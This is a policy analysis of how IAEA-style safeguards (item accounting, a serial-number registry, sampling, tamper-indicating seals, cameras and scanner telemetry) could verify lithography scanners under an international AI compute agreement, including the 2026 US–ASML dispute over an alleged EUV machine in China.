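The greatest advantage of scanners over uranium gas is that they can be counted. The IAEA classes uranium gas as bulk material, which inspectors must weigh and sample. Scanners are discrete, serial-numbered objects, like the fuel assemblies in a reactor, so inspectors can use item accounting, which tracks individual objects and involves no measurement error. If the register lists 40 scanners and inspectors find 39, one is missing. The essential equipment rule would also transfer directly, so a scanner would stay on the register until inspectors had seen it destroyed or disabled.

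A state could cheat an item count of fuel assemblies by using dummies or by removing some of the fuel pins from real ones, so the IAEA checks for both. The equivalent for lithography machines would be a scanner frame with the lens or light source missing. Numbering the most important parts, as inspectors did with rotor tubes, would make this harder.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 IAEA tools with possible versions for AI. She rates an inventory of data-centre hardware as low in feasibility because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. An inventory of scanners would need such a body too, but for most scanners the body could start from ASML's records and Dutch export licences, and would not have to rely on owners' declarations.

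It would be much harder to check what scanners are used for. The material balance works at an enrichment plant because uranium-235 cannot appear or disappear, so making a more enriched product changes the figures. The nearest equivalent in a fab would be to compare the passes each scanner logged with the number of wafers the fab declared. Inspectors could detect undeclared wafers this way if they knew how many passes each product needed, but they could not tell whether a fab that declared phone chips was making AI chips, because the two need about the same number of passes on the same manufacturing process.

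Inspectors could not use environmental sampling on scanners either. Uranium particles in an enrichment plant can show what it made long after the product is gone. Light leaves no comparable trace in a scanner, and the wafer carries the printed pattern out of the fab. Inspectors would have to rely on the masks, the scanner's data, or chips found later elsewhere.

The bargain over cascade halls shows that companies with valuable secrets will accept surprise visits if they can negotiate the rules, but it might not work as well in fabs. Inspectors in a cascade hall can learn a lot from the pipes between the centrifuges without seeing how a centrifuge works. To tell an AI chip from a phone chip, inspectors in a fab would probably need to see part of the design, which is one of the things a fab and its customers most want to protect. Fabs could also reasonably complain that nearly everything their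 scanners print is legal. An enrichment plant's work is mostly legal too, but it has far fewer products and customers.

The Additional Protocol would help most in finding undeclared scanners. If sellers and buyers both reported each transfer, inspectors could look for mismatches. Nuclear suppliers also keep "trigger lists" of equipment that they will export only if the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. Scanner makers could likewise sell only to fabs that accepted inspection.

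Inspectors would need faster access to suspicious sites than the Iran deal gave them. Under that deal, a dispute over an undeclared site could last 24 days: 14 for the two sides to reach an arrangement, 7 for the other parties to advise, and 3 for Iran to comply. Uranium particles would probably still be there after 24 days, but a scanner might have been moved, and inspectors could not work out where it had gone from an empty room with the right power and cooling connections.

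Any such system would also be new to the countries that matter most. Under voluntary agreements, the IAEA inspects only selected facilities in China, the United States and the three other nuclear-weapon states that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Each state offers a list of facilities and can withdraw material from safeguards on agreed terms. The IAEA's "item-specific" agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan might be a better legal model because they can cover named equipment as well as nuclear material.

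### How many scanners would matter

Scanners also need an equivalent of the significant quantity. For centrifuges, the calculation is simple. Making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, by a common rule of thumb. An IR-1 centrifuge provides about 0.8 of these units a year, so a state would need to run about 6,250 of them for a year. The 5,060 that the deal left at Natanz would have taken about 15 months.

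For scanners, the equivalent formula is:

chips per year = N × W × H × A × G / P

N is the number of scanners, W is the number of wafers each scanner can expose per hour, and H is the number of hours in a year (8,760). A is availability, the fraction of its theoretical maximum output that a scanner achieves after breakdowns, maintenance and waiting. P is the number of passes each wafer needs, and G is the number of good chips on a finished wafer.

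The American Enterprise Institute puts W at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. Its ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year assumes 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year. At 330 wafers an hour, the ceiling would be 2.9 million.

Realistic values for the other inputs have to be assumed. If a scanner is available 60 percent of the time, it would make about 1.45 million passes a year. That is enough for 36,000 wafers if each needs 40 immersion passes and dry scanners print the coarser layers. About 60 large AI chips of about 800 mm² fit on a wafer. If a third of them work, each wafer yields 20 good chips, and one scanner could support production of about 720,000 a year.

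To find how many diverted scanners would matter, the formula can be turned round. If Q is the number of chips per year that an agreement is meant to prevent, then:

N = Q × P / (W × H × A × G)

The table shows the result for two values of Q. The favourable case uses the maximum of 2.9 million passes and the fewest passes per wafer. The unfavourable case assumes frequent stoppages, a yield of 20 percent, and no dry scanners, so immersion machines must print all of the about 80 layers.

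| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 330 | 275 | 275 |
| Availability | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Passes per wafer | 24 | 40 | 80 |
| Good chips per wafer | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Chips per scanner per year | 4.8 million | 720,000 | 145,000 |
| Scanners for 100,000 chips a year | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Scanners for 1 million chips a year | 0.2 | 1.4 | 7 |

The engineering assumptions change the answer by a factor of about 33, but even in the unfavourable case one scanner could print 100,000 chips in a year. Printing a million in a year would take between one and seven scanners. The choice of Q therefore matters at least as much as the engineering, and it is a political decision about how much hidden computing power would be dangerous. If AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips, Q will have to fall.

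These figures treat scanners as the only constraint, which makes cheating look easier than it would be. A secret fab would also need etching and deposition machines, and the American Enterprise Institute counts memory and packaging as separate bottlenecks for China's AI chips. The fab's operators would probably want at least two or three immersion scanners so that one breakdown would not stop production. But inspectors could not assume a state would take more than the minimum, so the safest significant quantity is a single immersion scanner.

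If an agreement set a higher threshold, it would need a separate figure for EUV scanners, just as safeguards have separate figures for high and low enriched uranium. At an assumed 160 wafers an hour and 60 percent availability, an EUV scanner making one pass for each of the dozen finest layers could pattern those layers on about 70,000 wafers a year. That is roughly twice as many as an immersion scanner could handle, and a larger share of the chips would probably work.

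By the same arithmetic, a secret programme would need only a small share of a legitimate fleet. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing in its AI processors, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Making that many would take about two scanners in the middle case and about eleven in the unfavourable case. Chinese fabs have received about 340 immersion scanners, so a hidden programme as large as Huawei's declared one could take between 0.7 and 3 percent of their time. The IAEA calls the nuclear equivalent protracted diversion, in which a state removes material in many small amounts. Inspectors would have to find the diverted time in the scanners' usage records.

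The timeliness goal for a stolen scanner depends on how soon it could produce chips. Suppose a state needs three months to move and reinstall it. The first wafers would then take about three more months to go through 80 or more layers, at roughly a layer a day. If inspectors counted scanners once a year and the state took one just after a count, it could have six months of production before anyone noticed, or about 360,000 chips in the middle case. With a count every three months, inspectors would discover the loss about when the scanner was ready to start.

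A declared fab could begin making forbidden chips without moving anything. It could finish its first batch about three months after starting, and with 20 scanners it would need two or three days of exposure time to print 100,000 chips. Inspectors would therefore need to check scanner use more often than they count scanners.

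## A registry of every scanner

Inspectors who count scanners every few months need a list to count against. No published proposal sets one out in detail, but Scher and Thiergart describe a similar system for AI chips, in which every firm along the supply chain would document what it transfers and stores, and inspectors would audit inventories at fabs. The scanner list would be much shorter, starting with perhaps 1,300 to 1,800 EUV and immersion machines.

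### What each entry would hold

| Field | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Machine serial number | The maker's number on the main frame | Gives the scanner a fixed identity |
| Module serial numbers | Light source, projection optics, wafer stage, reticle stage | Exposes stripped machines and machines built from spares |
| Model and upgrade level | Model at delivery, plus every upgrade since | Shows what the scanner can print, and how fast |
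| Owner and operator | The legal owner, and the firm that runs the scanner if different | Shows who has to report changes |
| Location | Building and position on the fab floor | Lets an inspector find the scanner |
| Status | In transit, being installed, running, idle, in storage, away for repair, retired or destroyed | Explains a scanner that is not running, or not in its fab |

The upgrade level matters because a machine's model name doesn't reflect later upgrades. According to a December 2025 Financial Times headline listed in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, China had increased its output of AI chips by upgrading older ASML machines.

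The registry has to record owner and location in separate fields. SMIC's one EUV scanner is still in the Netherlands, so a registry that recorded only owners would wrongly suggest that China has an EUV machine, while one that recorded only locations would miss SMIC's claim to it. Scanners can also be away from their owners for ordinary reasons such as repair. *Asia to remain center of chip industry despite West's push*, on the website of EDB, Singapore's investment agency, describes ASML's repair and refurbishment centres in Asia, the largest of which is in Taoyuan, Taiwan. That centre overhauls ASML's oldest surviving product line, which this registry would leave out, but immersion scanners will probably need similar work as they age.

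### What owners would have to report

Scher and colleagues would require two weeks' notice before an AI chip moves. The same notice would be easy to give for scanners, which take much longer to pack. The sender would report the departure and the receiver the arrival, so a scanner that left one fab and never reached the next would soon show up as overdue. Buyer and seller would both report a sale. After an upgrade, the fab and the company that did the work would each report it within a few days.

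A state could take a scanner from a warehouse without disrupting a production line, so the owner should report putting a scanner into storage as promptly as moving one. Inspectors could then seal the machine.

Scrapping needs the strictest rule, because a state could hide a scanner by reporting it as destroyed. Inspectors would have to watch the optics and stages being destroyed, or enter any surviving modules in the registry as spares. ASML could confirm much of this for EUV machines. Its chief executive says in a May 2026 TechCrunch interview, *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*, that every EUV tool the company has shipped is either in use with a customer or has been dismantled and returned.

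### Comparing makers' records with states' declarations

The main check would compare two lists. ASML, Nikon and any other maker would give the registry the serial number, model, date and destination of every scanner they had shipped. Each state would separately declare the scanners on its territory. The registry's staff would then match the lists by serial number rather than by total, because the totals can agree even when one scanner is missing and an undeclared one has taken its place.

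A scanner that a maker shipped but no state declares is the most worrying mismatch. Its last known owner would have to show where it went, with a resale contract or proof of destruction. If a state declares a scanner that no maker has listed, someone may have made a typing error or assembled the machine from parts. Different addresses for the same scanner would usually mean its owner had moved or resold it without telling the maker.

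The check works because a state hiding a scanner would need its lie to match records kept by a company in another country. Nuclear inspectors have caught a contradiction this way. Syria bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral, and told the IAEA that it was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The IAEA included the discrepancy in a report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

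Comparing the maker's list with the state's declaration is a much weaker check for scanners made in China. Sterling's article *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* describes Shanghai Aishengna as state-owned, so both records would come from the Chinese state.

Even honest states would produce many mismatches at first. Some immersion scanners are nearly 20 years old and have changed hands, and makers' records of their locations probably become less accurate with each sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that undeclared transfers or mismatched inventories could lead to sanctions or the loss of future equipment. A scanner registry would need an initial period, perhaps six months, when states could correct their declarations without penalty. Otherwise a state that found an old scanner missing from its list would have a reason not to report it.

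Inspectors would then visit every scanner on the list, read its serial numbers and attach a tag. Any mistake in the opening inventory would carry over into every later count, so they would check every machine even though checking a sample would be cheaper.

### Keeping track of modules

Over 15 years, a fab might replace a scanner's laser, both stages and some of its optics, and an upgrade might change its model. The registry needs a rule for deciding whether it is still the same scanner. The simplest rule is to tie a scanner's identity to its main frame. If a fab replaces the frame, the registry closes the old entry and opens a new one. It records any other replacement as an update to the existing entry.

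The old modules also need tracking, because a fab that upgraded ten scanners and kept the parts it removed might eventually have most of an eleventh. The registry could adapt the Iran deal's rule for spare centrifuges and let a fab receive a new module only when it handed in the old one or destroyed it in front of inspectors. Fabs lose money whenever a scanner stops, so the registry would have to allow each of them a small declared stock of spares on site.

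Tracking every part would be impossible. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) counts about 700,000 parts in an EUV scanner, including those inside its subsystems. The registry should instead track a few modules that every scanner needs and very few companies can make. For EUV, these include the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both German firms.

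These suppliers' records would provide another count. The number of optics sets Zeiss has delivered should equal the number of scanners plus registered spares and destroyed sets. ASML owns about a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics business, so the two aren't fully independent, but a false entry would still require both companies to alter their records.

Probably no one could build a working EUV scanner from diverted modules. Gilli and colleagues argue that the hardest part is making the subsystems work together without their heat and vibration disturbing one another, and that ASML's engineers learned how to do this over decades. Immersion scanners are a more realistic concern, because Chinese fabs already have hundreds of them and people who know how to run them.

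### How many scanners inspectors would have to check

After the opening inventory, inspectors might check only some of the scanners each time. Suppose the registry lists N scanners, d of them are missing, and inspectors pick n at random. The chance that they fail to pick one particular missing scanner is 1 − n/N, and the chance that they fail to pick any of the d is about (1 − n/N)^d. If they are willing to accept a chance b of missing them all, they set this equal to b and solve for n:

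n ≈ N × (1 − b^(1/d))

If five of the 343 immersion scanners delivered to China were missing, inspectors would need to check 343 × (1 − 0.1^0.2), or about 127, to have a 90 percent chance (b = 0.1) of finding at least one missing. The exact calculation gives 126, so the approximation is one scanner higher than necessary.

| Scanners missing out of 343 | Checks for 90% confidence | Checks for 95% confidence |
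|---|---|---|
| 1 | 309 | 326 |
| 2 | 235 | 267 |
| 5 | 127 | 155 |
| 10 | 71 | 89 |
| 20 | 38 | 48 |

Sampling therefore saves a lot of work only when inspectors are looking for a large diversion. Since even one missing scanner would matter, they would need the 309 checks, which is close to a full count.

They could instead check a smaller sample repeatedly. With 127 random checks every three months, each round has a 37 percent chance of finding one missing scanner, and the cumulative chance reaches 90 percent after five rounds, or 15 months. If the state needed six months to move the scanner and finish its first wafers, the scanner could have been in production for nine months by then.

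The savings in travel are smaller still, because scanners are grouped in fabs. Suppose the 343 were spread over 34 fabs, with about ten in each. A random sample of 127 scanners would have only about a 1 percent chance of missing any given fab, so inspectors would have to visit almost all of them. Counting the rest of the scanners during those visits would take little extra time. Inspectors could save travel by choosing whole fabs at random, but if all five missing scanners came from one fab, visiting 37 percent of the fabs would give only a 37 percent chance of detecting the loss.

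The formula also assumes that an inspector who visits a missing scanner's position always notices that it is gone. If a convincing dummy would fool the inspector one time in five, inspectors would need about 158 checks instead of 127. A state could also show the same scanner at two fabs on different days, so inspectors would read module numbers as well as the nameplate and visit some fabs at the same time.

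Even if inspectors visited all 343 listed positions and found every machine in place, they would not learn of a scanner that was never listed. To find one, they would have to rely on makers' and suppliers' records or on intelligence. Counting the scanners also would not show what they had been printing.

### The June 2026 dispute over an EUV scanner

In 2026 the United States and ASML disagreed in public about whether a scanner was missing. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senior ASML executives in several meetings that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China, according to *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Bloomberg reported the meetings in June. Anonymous senior officials told Bloomberg that ASML had also exported equipment associated with EUV, which Tom's Hardware says included systems for transporting the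 machines. The officials declined to provide evidence because the information was sensitive. Gore-Langton notes that the United States had raised such suspicions before, also without evidence.

ASML said on 19 June that it had never shipped China an EUV machine, or any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine", according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. ASML's count of 314 working and 26 retired scanners came from an internal presentation titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". In it, the company also argued that it would notice an interruption in the data that EUV scanners send it.

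The Dutch government mostly supported the company. On the day of the denial, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma called the country's export checks "incredibly robust", according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma heeft vertrouwen in toezicht op export chiptechnologie* (2026). He would not discuss individual cases but said the state was taking no action at that time. In a 2 July interview for The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, he said the government was not investigating the claim.

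By then ASML had asked repeatedly for evidence and received none. The Economist reports that some people briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole scanner had reached China, but some thought components could have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties.

No evidence seems to have become public since. Gilli and colleagues noted the lack of evidence at the end of July, and by November the two governments were arguing about the MATCH Act instead. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* that US lawmakers want to attach the act to the annual defence bill in December, and that Sjoerdsma told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

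ASML's count is good evidence about complete scanners. The company has few EUV customers to track, and a false statement to US officials would be very risky for it. But nobody outside ASML has published a check of the count, and some machines don't clearly fit either of its two categories. The Economist describes the 340 as every EUV machine ASML has produced. ASML sold almost one a week in 2025, so some are always in crates or being installed. SMIC's scanner in the Netherlands isn't operating in a fab either, and ASML has not said publicly whether the 26 include that scanner. These gaps probably have innocent explanations, but an auditor would ask about them.

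### What an independent registry would have settled

Bloomberg observed that ASML had to prove a negative. A registry would have made this easier, because inspectors could have confirmed the location of every known scanner without searching China. They would have needed to see 314 machines and the remains or destruction records of 26 more. If they had accounted for all 340, no complete ASML scanner could have been in China. Sampling would not have helped much, because finding one missing scanner among 314 with 90 percent confidence takes 283 checks. But a handful of companies own most of the machines, so a full count might have taken weeks rather than years.

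The claim about components would have been harder to settle. ASML's denial covers only what ASML itself shipped, not sales by its suppliers. The words "specially designed" may also exclude parts that EUV and DUV scanners share. A registry of main modules could have shown whether any optics or light sources were missing, but not whether a supplier had sold smaller parts. It would have covered transport equipment only if its designers had included it.

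China also has its own prototype EUV machine. The Economist cites a Reuters report that former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025 and were testing it in a laboratory in Shenzhen. If the American information came from signs of EUV work in China, the prototype might explain it. Accounting for every ASML scanner would have made that explanation more likely but could not have proved it.

Officials might have been more willing to share their information confidentially with an independent body than with ASML or the press. States sometimes pass intelligence to the IAEA this way, and the agency can then ask questions or request access. But they do so voluntarily, and a registry could not have forced Washington to share what it knew. Inspectors would also have needed the right to visit an undeclared site in China.

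### Data exchanges in arms control treaties

The United States and Russia kept similar registries of their nuclear missiles and bombers under the New START treaty of 2010. They exchanged full databases every six months and reported most changes within five days. Each missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier, which inspectors could read on site, and each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The exchanges continued until Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

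The detail in such declarations makes cheating harder. Inspectors need to know about most of a state's sites to disprove a national total, but a visit to one base can expose a false entry if the state declares how many missiles are at each base. Similarly, inspectors would struggle to disprove a declaration of "343 scanners", but could check a claim of "12 scanners in this hall" in an afternoon.

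Arms control also offers a precedent for the opening inventory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave each side 60 days to inspect the other's declared bases and compare what it found with the initial data. Scanner inspectors would probably need longer, because they would have to deal with more owners and enter working cleanrooms.

The two countries could check some of each other's data by satellite, and the treaties banned interference with those checks. Satellites can't count scanners inside a fab, but a scanner registry could be checked against the makers' records. Arms control inspectors never had an independent source like this, because neither country bought its missiles from foreign companies.

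### Who would hold the data

A complete registry would contain valuable secrets. Samsung could use TSMC's entries to estimate its rival's capacity and costs, and a military planner could use them to choose targets. China would have particular reason to worry while the MATCH Act is before Congress, because American officials could use a list of which fab had which machine to see where the bill's limits on servicing would do the most damage. China might refuse to declare its scanners unless the agreement also protected their servicing, or at least prohibited using registry data for export controls.

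ASML already has much of the data, and fabs trust it with their secrets. But it was the accused party in June 2026, and it earns money from the customers it would be reporting on. The Dutch government has licence records and more legal authority, but it was also defending its export checks then, and it has no comparable records for scanners made by Nikon or Chinese companies.

A technical body under the treaty would be a better choice. The one that Scher and colleagues propose would already track equipment sales, so it would receive much of the information. Its staff could see full entries, while other governments saw only national totals for each model. New START worked similarly. The public got summary figures, and each side kept the other's detailed data confidential.

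A state could encrypt details such as a scanner's upgrade level or position on the fab floor before submitting them to the registry, then give inspectors keys only for the entries they selected for a visit. The state could not change an entry later without leaving a trace, because the registry would already have the encrypted copy. The registry's staff would still need to read the serial numbers to compare the state's list with the makers' lists.

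## Seals and cameras on scanners

A registry lists where every scanner should be, but inspectors would visit each fab only every few months. Seals and cameras could show whether anyone had moved or opened a scanner between visits. Smartt explains in *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)* that seals alert inspectors to tampering but do not block access. A state could cut the seal off a scanner in seconds, but it would then have to explain the damage.

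### The seals nuclear inspectors use

Most nuclear seals are loops. An inspector threads a wire or fibre through whatever must stay closed, such as a cask lid and its rim, and joins the ends inside a small seal body.

The oldest type of seal still in use is the metal cap seal, which dates from the 1960s. According to the IAEA, it has a copper cap that snaps onto a base, and both parts have unique markings on the inside. To check it, the inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal to Vienna, so the final result comes only after the visit. An expert quoted by Nuclear Engineering International says examining the returned seals takes about two staff and is "relatively subjective".

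The IAEA is gradually replacing this seal with one made of aluminium and polycarbonate, which inspectors can check on the spot. It has patterns etched into its surfaces and needs no battery. A handheld reader confirms its identity and records who attached it, where and when.

Fibre-optic seals use a loop of optical fibre instead of wire. In one common type, closing the seal cuts some of the strands at random, which leaves a pattern of light that the inspector can photograph and compare later. Electronic seals send light around the loop continuously and record the time of any interruption. Inspectors can open and reuse them, so they suit equipment that people need to reach regularly, and some can report over a remote link. The newest model had reached eight facilities in four states by mid-2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency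 Safeguards* (2025). In August 2026 the IAEA (2026) asked manufacturers for quotes to make it.

The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2023 the agency received data remotely from 165 facilities.

The remote link matters because a seal without one is useful only if an inspector can return to read it. The IAEA stopped all its verification on the ground in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026). *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the agency's first goal on returning would be to check whether its seals were intact and whether any material was missing. Inspectors might still be able to tell whether the seals were intact after a long gap, but the seals could not raise an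 alarm during it. In Ukraine, where the war has limited inspectors' access to some facilities, electronic seals and other remote equipment have helped the IAEA keep track of nuclear material.

### Cameras and laser curtains

IAEA cameras usually take still pictures at set intervals, and inspectors look through them for anything that should not have happened. This takes a lot of time, and almost every picture shows nothing unusual. The IAEA has authorised software that does part of the review at seven facilities in Canada.

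The IAEA also uses laser curtains, which scan an area and record an event when something enters it. By the end of 2024 it had installed them at five facilities in four states. One curtain can cover a whole group of fuel casks, so inspectors do not have to seal each one. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* planned tests of short-wavelength radar, which might do the same job more cheaply in small rooms and cabinets.

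A laser curtain could be easier for a fab to accept than a camera, because it records that something crossed a boundary without photographing the surroundings.

### How well seals resist tampering

In the best-known tests, done in the 1990s, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined 79 kinds of passive seal, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that the team defeated every one with quick, simple methods. A Los Alamos press release on the tests gives an average time of four minutes. On average, each extra dollar a seal cost added less than a second to the time needed to defeat it.

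These tests did not directly assess the seals that inspectors would put on scanners today. The IAEA's new passive and electronic seals came later, and Smartt notes that the agency's requirements are stricter than those commercial products meet. The Los Alamos team also judged that small, cheap changes could greatly improve many of the seals it had defeated. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) extended the work to 198 more seals. *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues) later recommended "adversarial" assessments, in which testers try to beat a system to find its weaknesses.

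The IAEA reports that its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 percent of the time in the year to June 2025. That figure accounts for equipment failures but doesn't measure resistance to tampering.

A state planning to steal a scanner would have months to practise on copies of a seal, so inspectors should use more than one type. If a skilled team could defeat each seal without leaving a trace half the time, it would defeat two seals of different designs only a quarter of the time, provided that skill with one did not help with the other. A camera pointed at the seals would make undetected tampering harder still. Smartt adds that inspectors should replace seal types periodically, because adversaries keep getting better at defeating them.

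### Where seals could go on a scanner

The IAEA's published field tests of these devices took place at nuclear sites, such as spent-fuel stores in Germany and Romania. None involved chipmaking equipment, so the best places for seals on a scanner have to be inferred from how the machine works. The intervals in the table are rough estimates, and a trial in one fab could replace them with measured figures within a year or two.

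| Sealing point | What a broken seal might mean | How often normal work would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Feet of the main frame, where they meet the floor | Someone is about to move the scanner | Almost never |
| Mounting points for the clamps that protect moving parts in transit | Someone is preparing the scanner for shipping | Almost never |
| Joints that hold the optics and stages in place | Someone has removed a main module | Every few years, for a replacement or upgrade |
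| Connection to the light source | Someone has removed or exchanged the source | Once or twice a year for DUV, more often for EUV |
| Service panels | Someone has reached inside | Every week or two |

The seals on the feet and the shipping points would be the most useful. Engineers have little reason to disturb either while a scanner is working, so a broken seal would nearly always justify a phone call. An electronic seal could report the break on the first day of the move. The scanner's first wafers would be an estimated six months away, so the treaty body would have most of that time to respond.

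Service panels are a poor place for seals. If engineers opened one sealed panel on each of 1,500 scanners every two weeks, they would break 39,000 seals a year, more than one and a half times the number the IAEA verified in 2025. Nearly all the breaks would be innocent, so inspectors would probably stop looking at them closely.

Three longer-lasting seals per scanner would be more manageable: one on the feet, one across the shipping points and one through the module joints. A fibre loop can be tens of metres long, so one loop could pass through several joints and end near the floor, where inspectors could read it without climbing on the machine. Sealing 1,500 scanners this way would take 4,500 seals, or 18,000 checks a year if inspectors read each seal every three months. That is still three-quarters of the IAEA's present total, but scanners are in far fewer buildings, and remote links would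 reduce the number of checks by hand.

Evidence of what a running scanner had printed would have to come from the machine's own data.

### What a cleanroom would allow

Fabs keep their air extremely clean because a particle much smaller than a grain of dust can ruin a chip. The metal cap seal would be a bad choice because inspectors have to cut its wire, which could shed particles, and because it contains copper, which fabs try to keep away from unfinished transistors. The IAEA's newer seal is a better starting point because it has an aluminium and polycarbonate body and attaches without tools. The fab would still want to test the wire and plastic before allowing them inside.

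Plastics and glues also give off small amounts of vapour. Ultraviolet light can turn some of these vapours into a film on a scanner's optics, so seals would have to be kept out of the clean gas around a DUV scanner's lenses and the vacuum inside an EUV scanner. Inspectors would want the scanner's maker to approve every material, because otherwise the fab could blame the seal for a fall in yield.

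A scanner's most sensitive parts sit on mounts that isolate them from floor vibration, and a tight cable across those mounts could carry vibration into them. Seals should therefore attach to the outer frame with some slack, and cameras should be mounted on the building rather than the scanner. Photoresist reacts to blue and ultraviolet light, so lithography bays have yellow lighting, and a camera could not use an ordinary white lamp.

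Fabs would probably object to cameras more than to seals. A camera pointed at a scanner's loading port could show how often wafers arrive, how long the machine is down and perhaps the labels on the masks. Wafers usually travel in carriers of 25, so a scanner processing 275 wafers an hour gets through a carrier every five and a half minutes. A picture every five minutes would record nearly every carrier, and a rival who obtained the pictures could work out the fab's output.

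Dismantling a scanner takes days at least, so one picture an hour would be enough for inspectors to see it happening, and would miss most of the wafer carriers. The camera could also point at the machine's feet and the route to the equipment exit, with a fixed cover blocking its view of the loading port. Fabs could check the pictures for secrets before releasing them, as long as the camera had digitally signed each one so that inspectors could detect any change.

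### Running, stored and retired scanners

Seals work best on equipment that nobody has a good reason to open. Engineers regularly need to get inside a running scanner, so inspectors can seal only the few points that don't need to be opened for maintenance. A stored scanner should stay shut for months, so opening it without notice would call for an explanation.

Some idle scanners remain in the cleanroom, connected and ready to restart when orders recover. Engineers could close the shutter between the light source and the scanner, and inspectors could seal it shut. The scanner cannot print without light, so the seal would be a check on whether it is used as well as where it is. The seal should be electronic, because the fab might want to restart the scanner at short notice. The fab would tell the treaty body, open the seal and start work, and the seal would record when it was opened.

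For longer storage, engineers would fit the shipping clamps and pack the scanner into crates. Inspectors should read the serial numbers of the main modules before the crates are closed, because otherwise they might seal a crate that holds only an empty frame. They could then seal each crate and put a laser curtain around all of them. The optics may need a supply of clean, dry gas, so the gas valves should be outside the seals. Keeping one essential module, such as the wafer stage, in a separate building would force a thief to break into two places.

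Owners have even less reason to move a retired scanner that is awaiting scrapping, but its optics and stages can still be valuable. Seals would stay on from the day the fab switched the scanner off until inspectors came to watch its destruction. Inspectors would first match the module numbers to the registry and seal the modules in place. When they returned, they would check the seals and read the numbers again before workers broke the optics and cut up the stages and frame. Any module the owner kept as a spare would go into its own sealed crate.

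An outside inspector could have used records like these to check ASML's account of its 26 retired EUV scanners during the June 2026 dispute.

### One maintenance visit

If the wafer stage of an immersion scanner fails, the fab can't replace it without breaking the seal through the module joints. At the availability assumed earlier, the scanner makes about 4,000 passes a day, so a fab that waited two days for an inspector would lose about 8,000 passes, enough for 200 finished wafers. Few fabs would accept that for every repair, so the treaty body would have to let people on site break the seal and attach a new one.

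The fab would first report the fault, the planned work and the serial number of the replacement stage. A fab employee would read the old seal with a handheld reader and photograph it while a field service engineer from the scanner's maker watched. The engineer would then open the seal and swap the stages. The old stage would go into a sealed crate.

Afterwards, the engineer would attach a new seal from a numbered stock, and the employee would read it. Both would sign the record, which would go to the treaty body the same day with the opening and closing times. At the next visit, an inspector would collect the old seal, check the new one and compare the stage's serial number with the registry. Inspectors would also count the unused seals, since a missing one could help someone hide an extra opening.

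The times a seal is opened and closed could expose some cheating. If a stage swap normally took two days and the seal stayed open for twelve, the treaty body would ask why. It would be harder to notice someone removing another part during the two days. Requiring two signatures helps only if the people signing have different employers and neither has a reason to lie. A fab that used its own engineers, or bought its scanner from a company owned by the same government, could supply both signatures itself. Inspectors would have to visit those fabs soon after each major repair and read the module numbers themselves.

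## Remote data and exposure logs as evidence of use

To find out what a scanner has been printing, inspectors would need its telemetry, the operating data it records and may send to its maker.

### What a scanner records

A scanner has to correct errors of a few nanometres while it runs, so it measures almost everything it does. TU Eindhoven's *Logs and models in complex engineering production systems* compares an ASML machine's logs to a diary of everything that happens inside the machine. For each wafer, the scanner can record the time, which mask it used, the dose (the amount of light that reaches each unit of area) and the measurements it used to focus and align the image. It also records errors, its software version and the number of pulses from its light source.

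Some of these records are very detailed. Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes lasers for DUV scanners, offers a tool that tracks the laser's behaviour in real time from one field to the next (Cymer 2015). The scanner also measures alignment marks on every wafer before exposing it. MathWorks' *ASML Develops Virtual Metrology Technology for Semiconductor Manufacturing with Machine Learning* describes ASML software that uses these measurements to estimate each wafer's overlay, because measuring overlay directly on every wafer would take too long.

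The data starts on the scanner's computers. Some goes to the fab's manufacturing system, which tells each machine what to print on which wafers. Diagnostic data can also pass through the fab's network and firewall to the maker. The fab controls that network, so it can block the data, but it may not be able to read all of it. @lithos_graphein writes that immersion scanners in China generate data that even the fabs running them cannot see, and worries about Chinese toolmakers obtaining it. Data that an operator could not read would help a verifier, because the operator would find it hard to fake.

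### What the maker receives

ASML collects event logs from thousands of machines in the field and uses them to diagnose failures in near real time, according to TU Eindhoven's *Visual Analysis of equipment failure patterns at ASML*. ASML has only ever put about 340 EUV scanners into use, so most of those machines must be of other kinds, and remote diagnosis is not limited to EUV.

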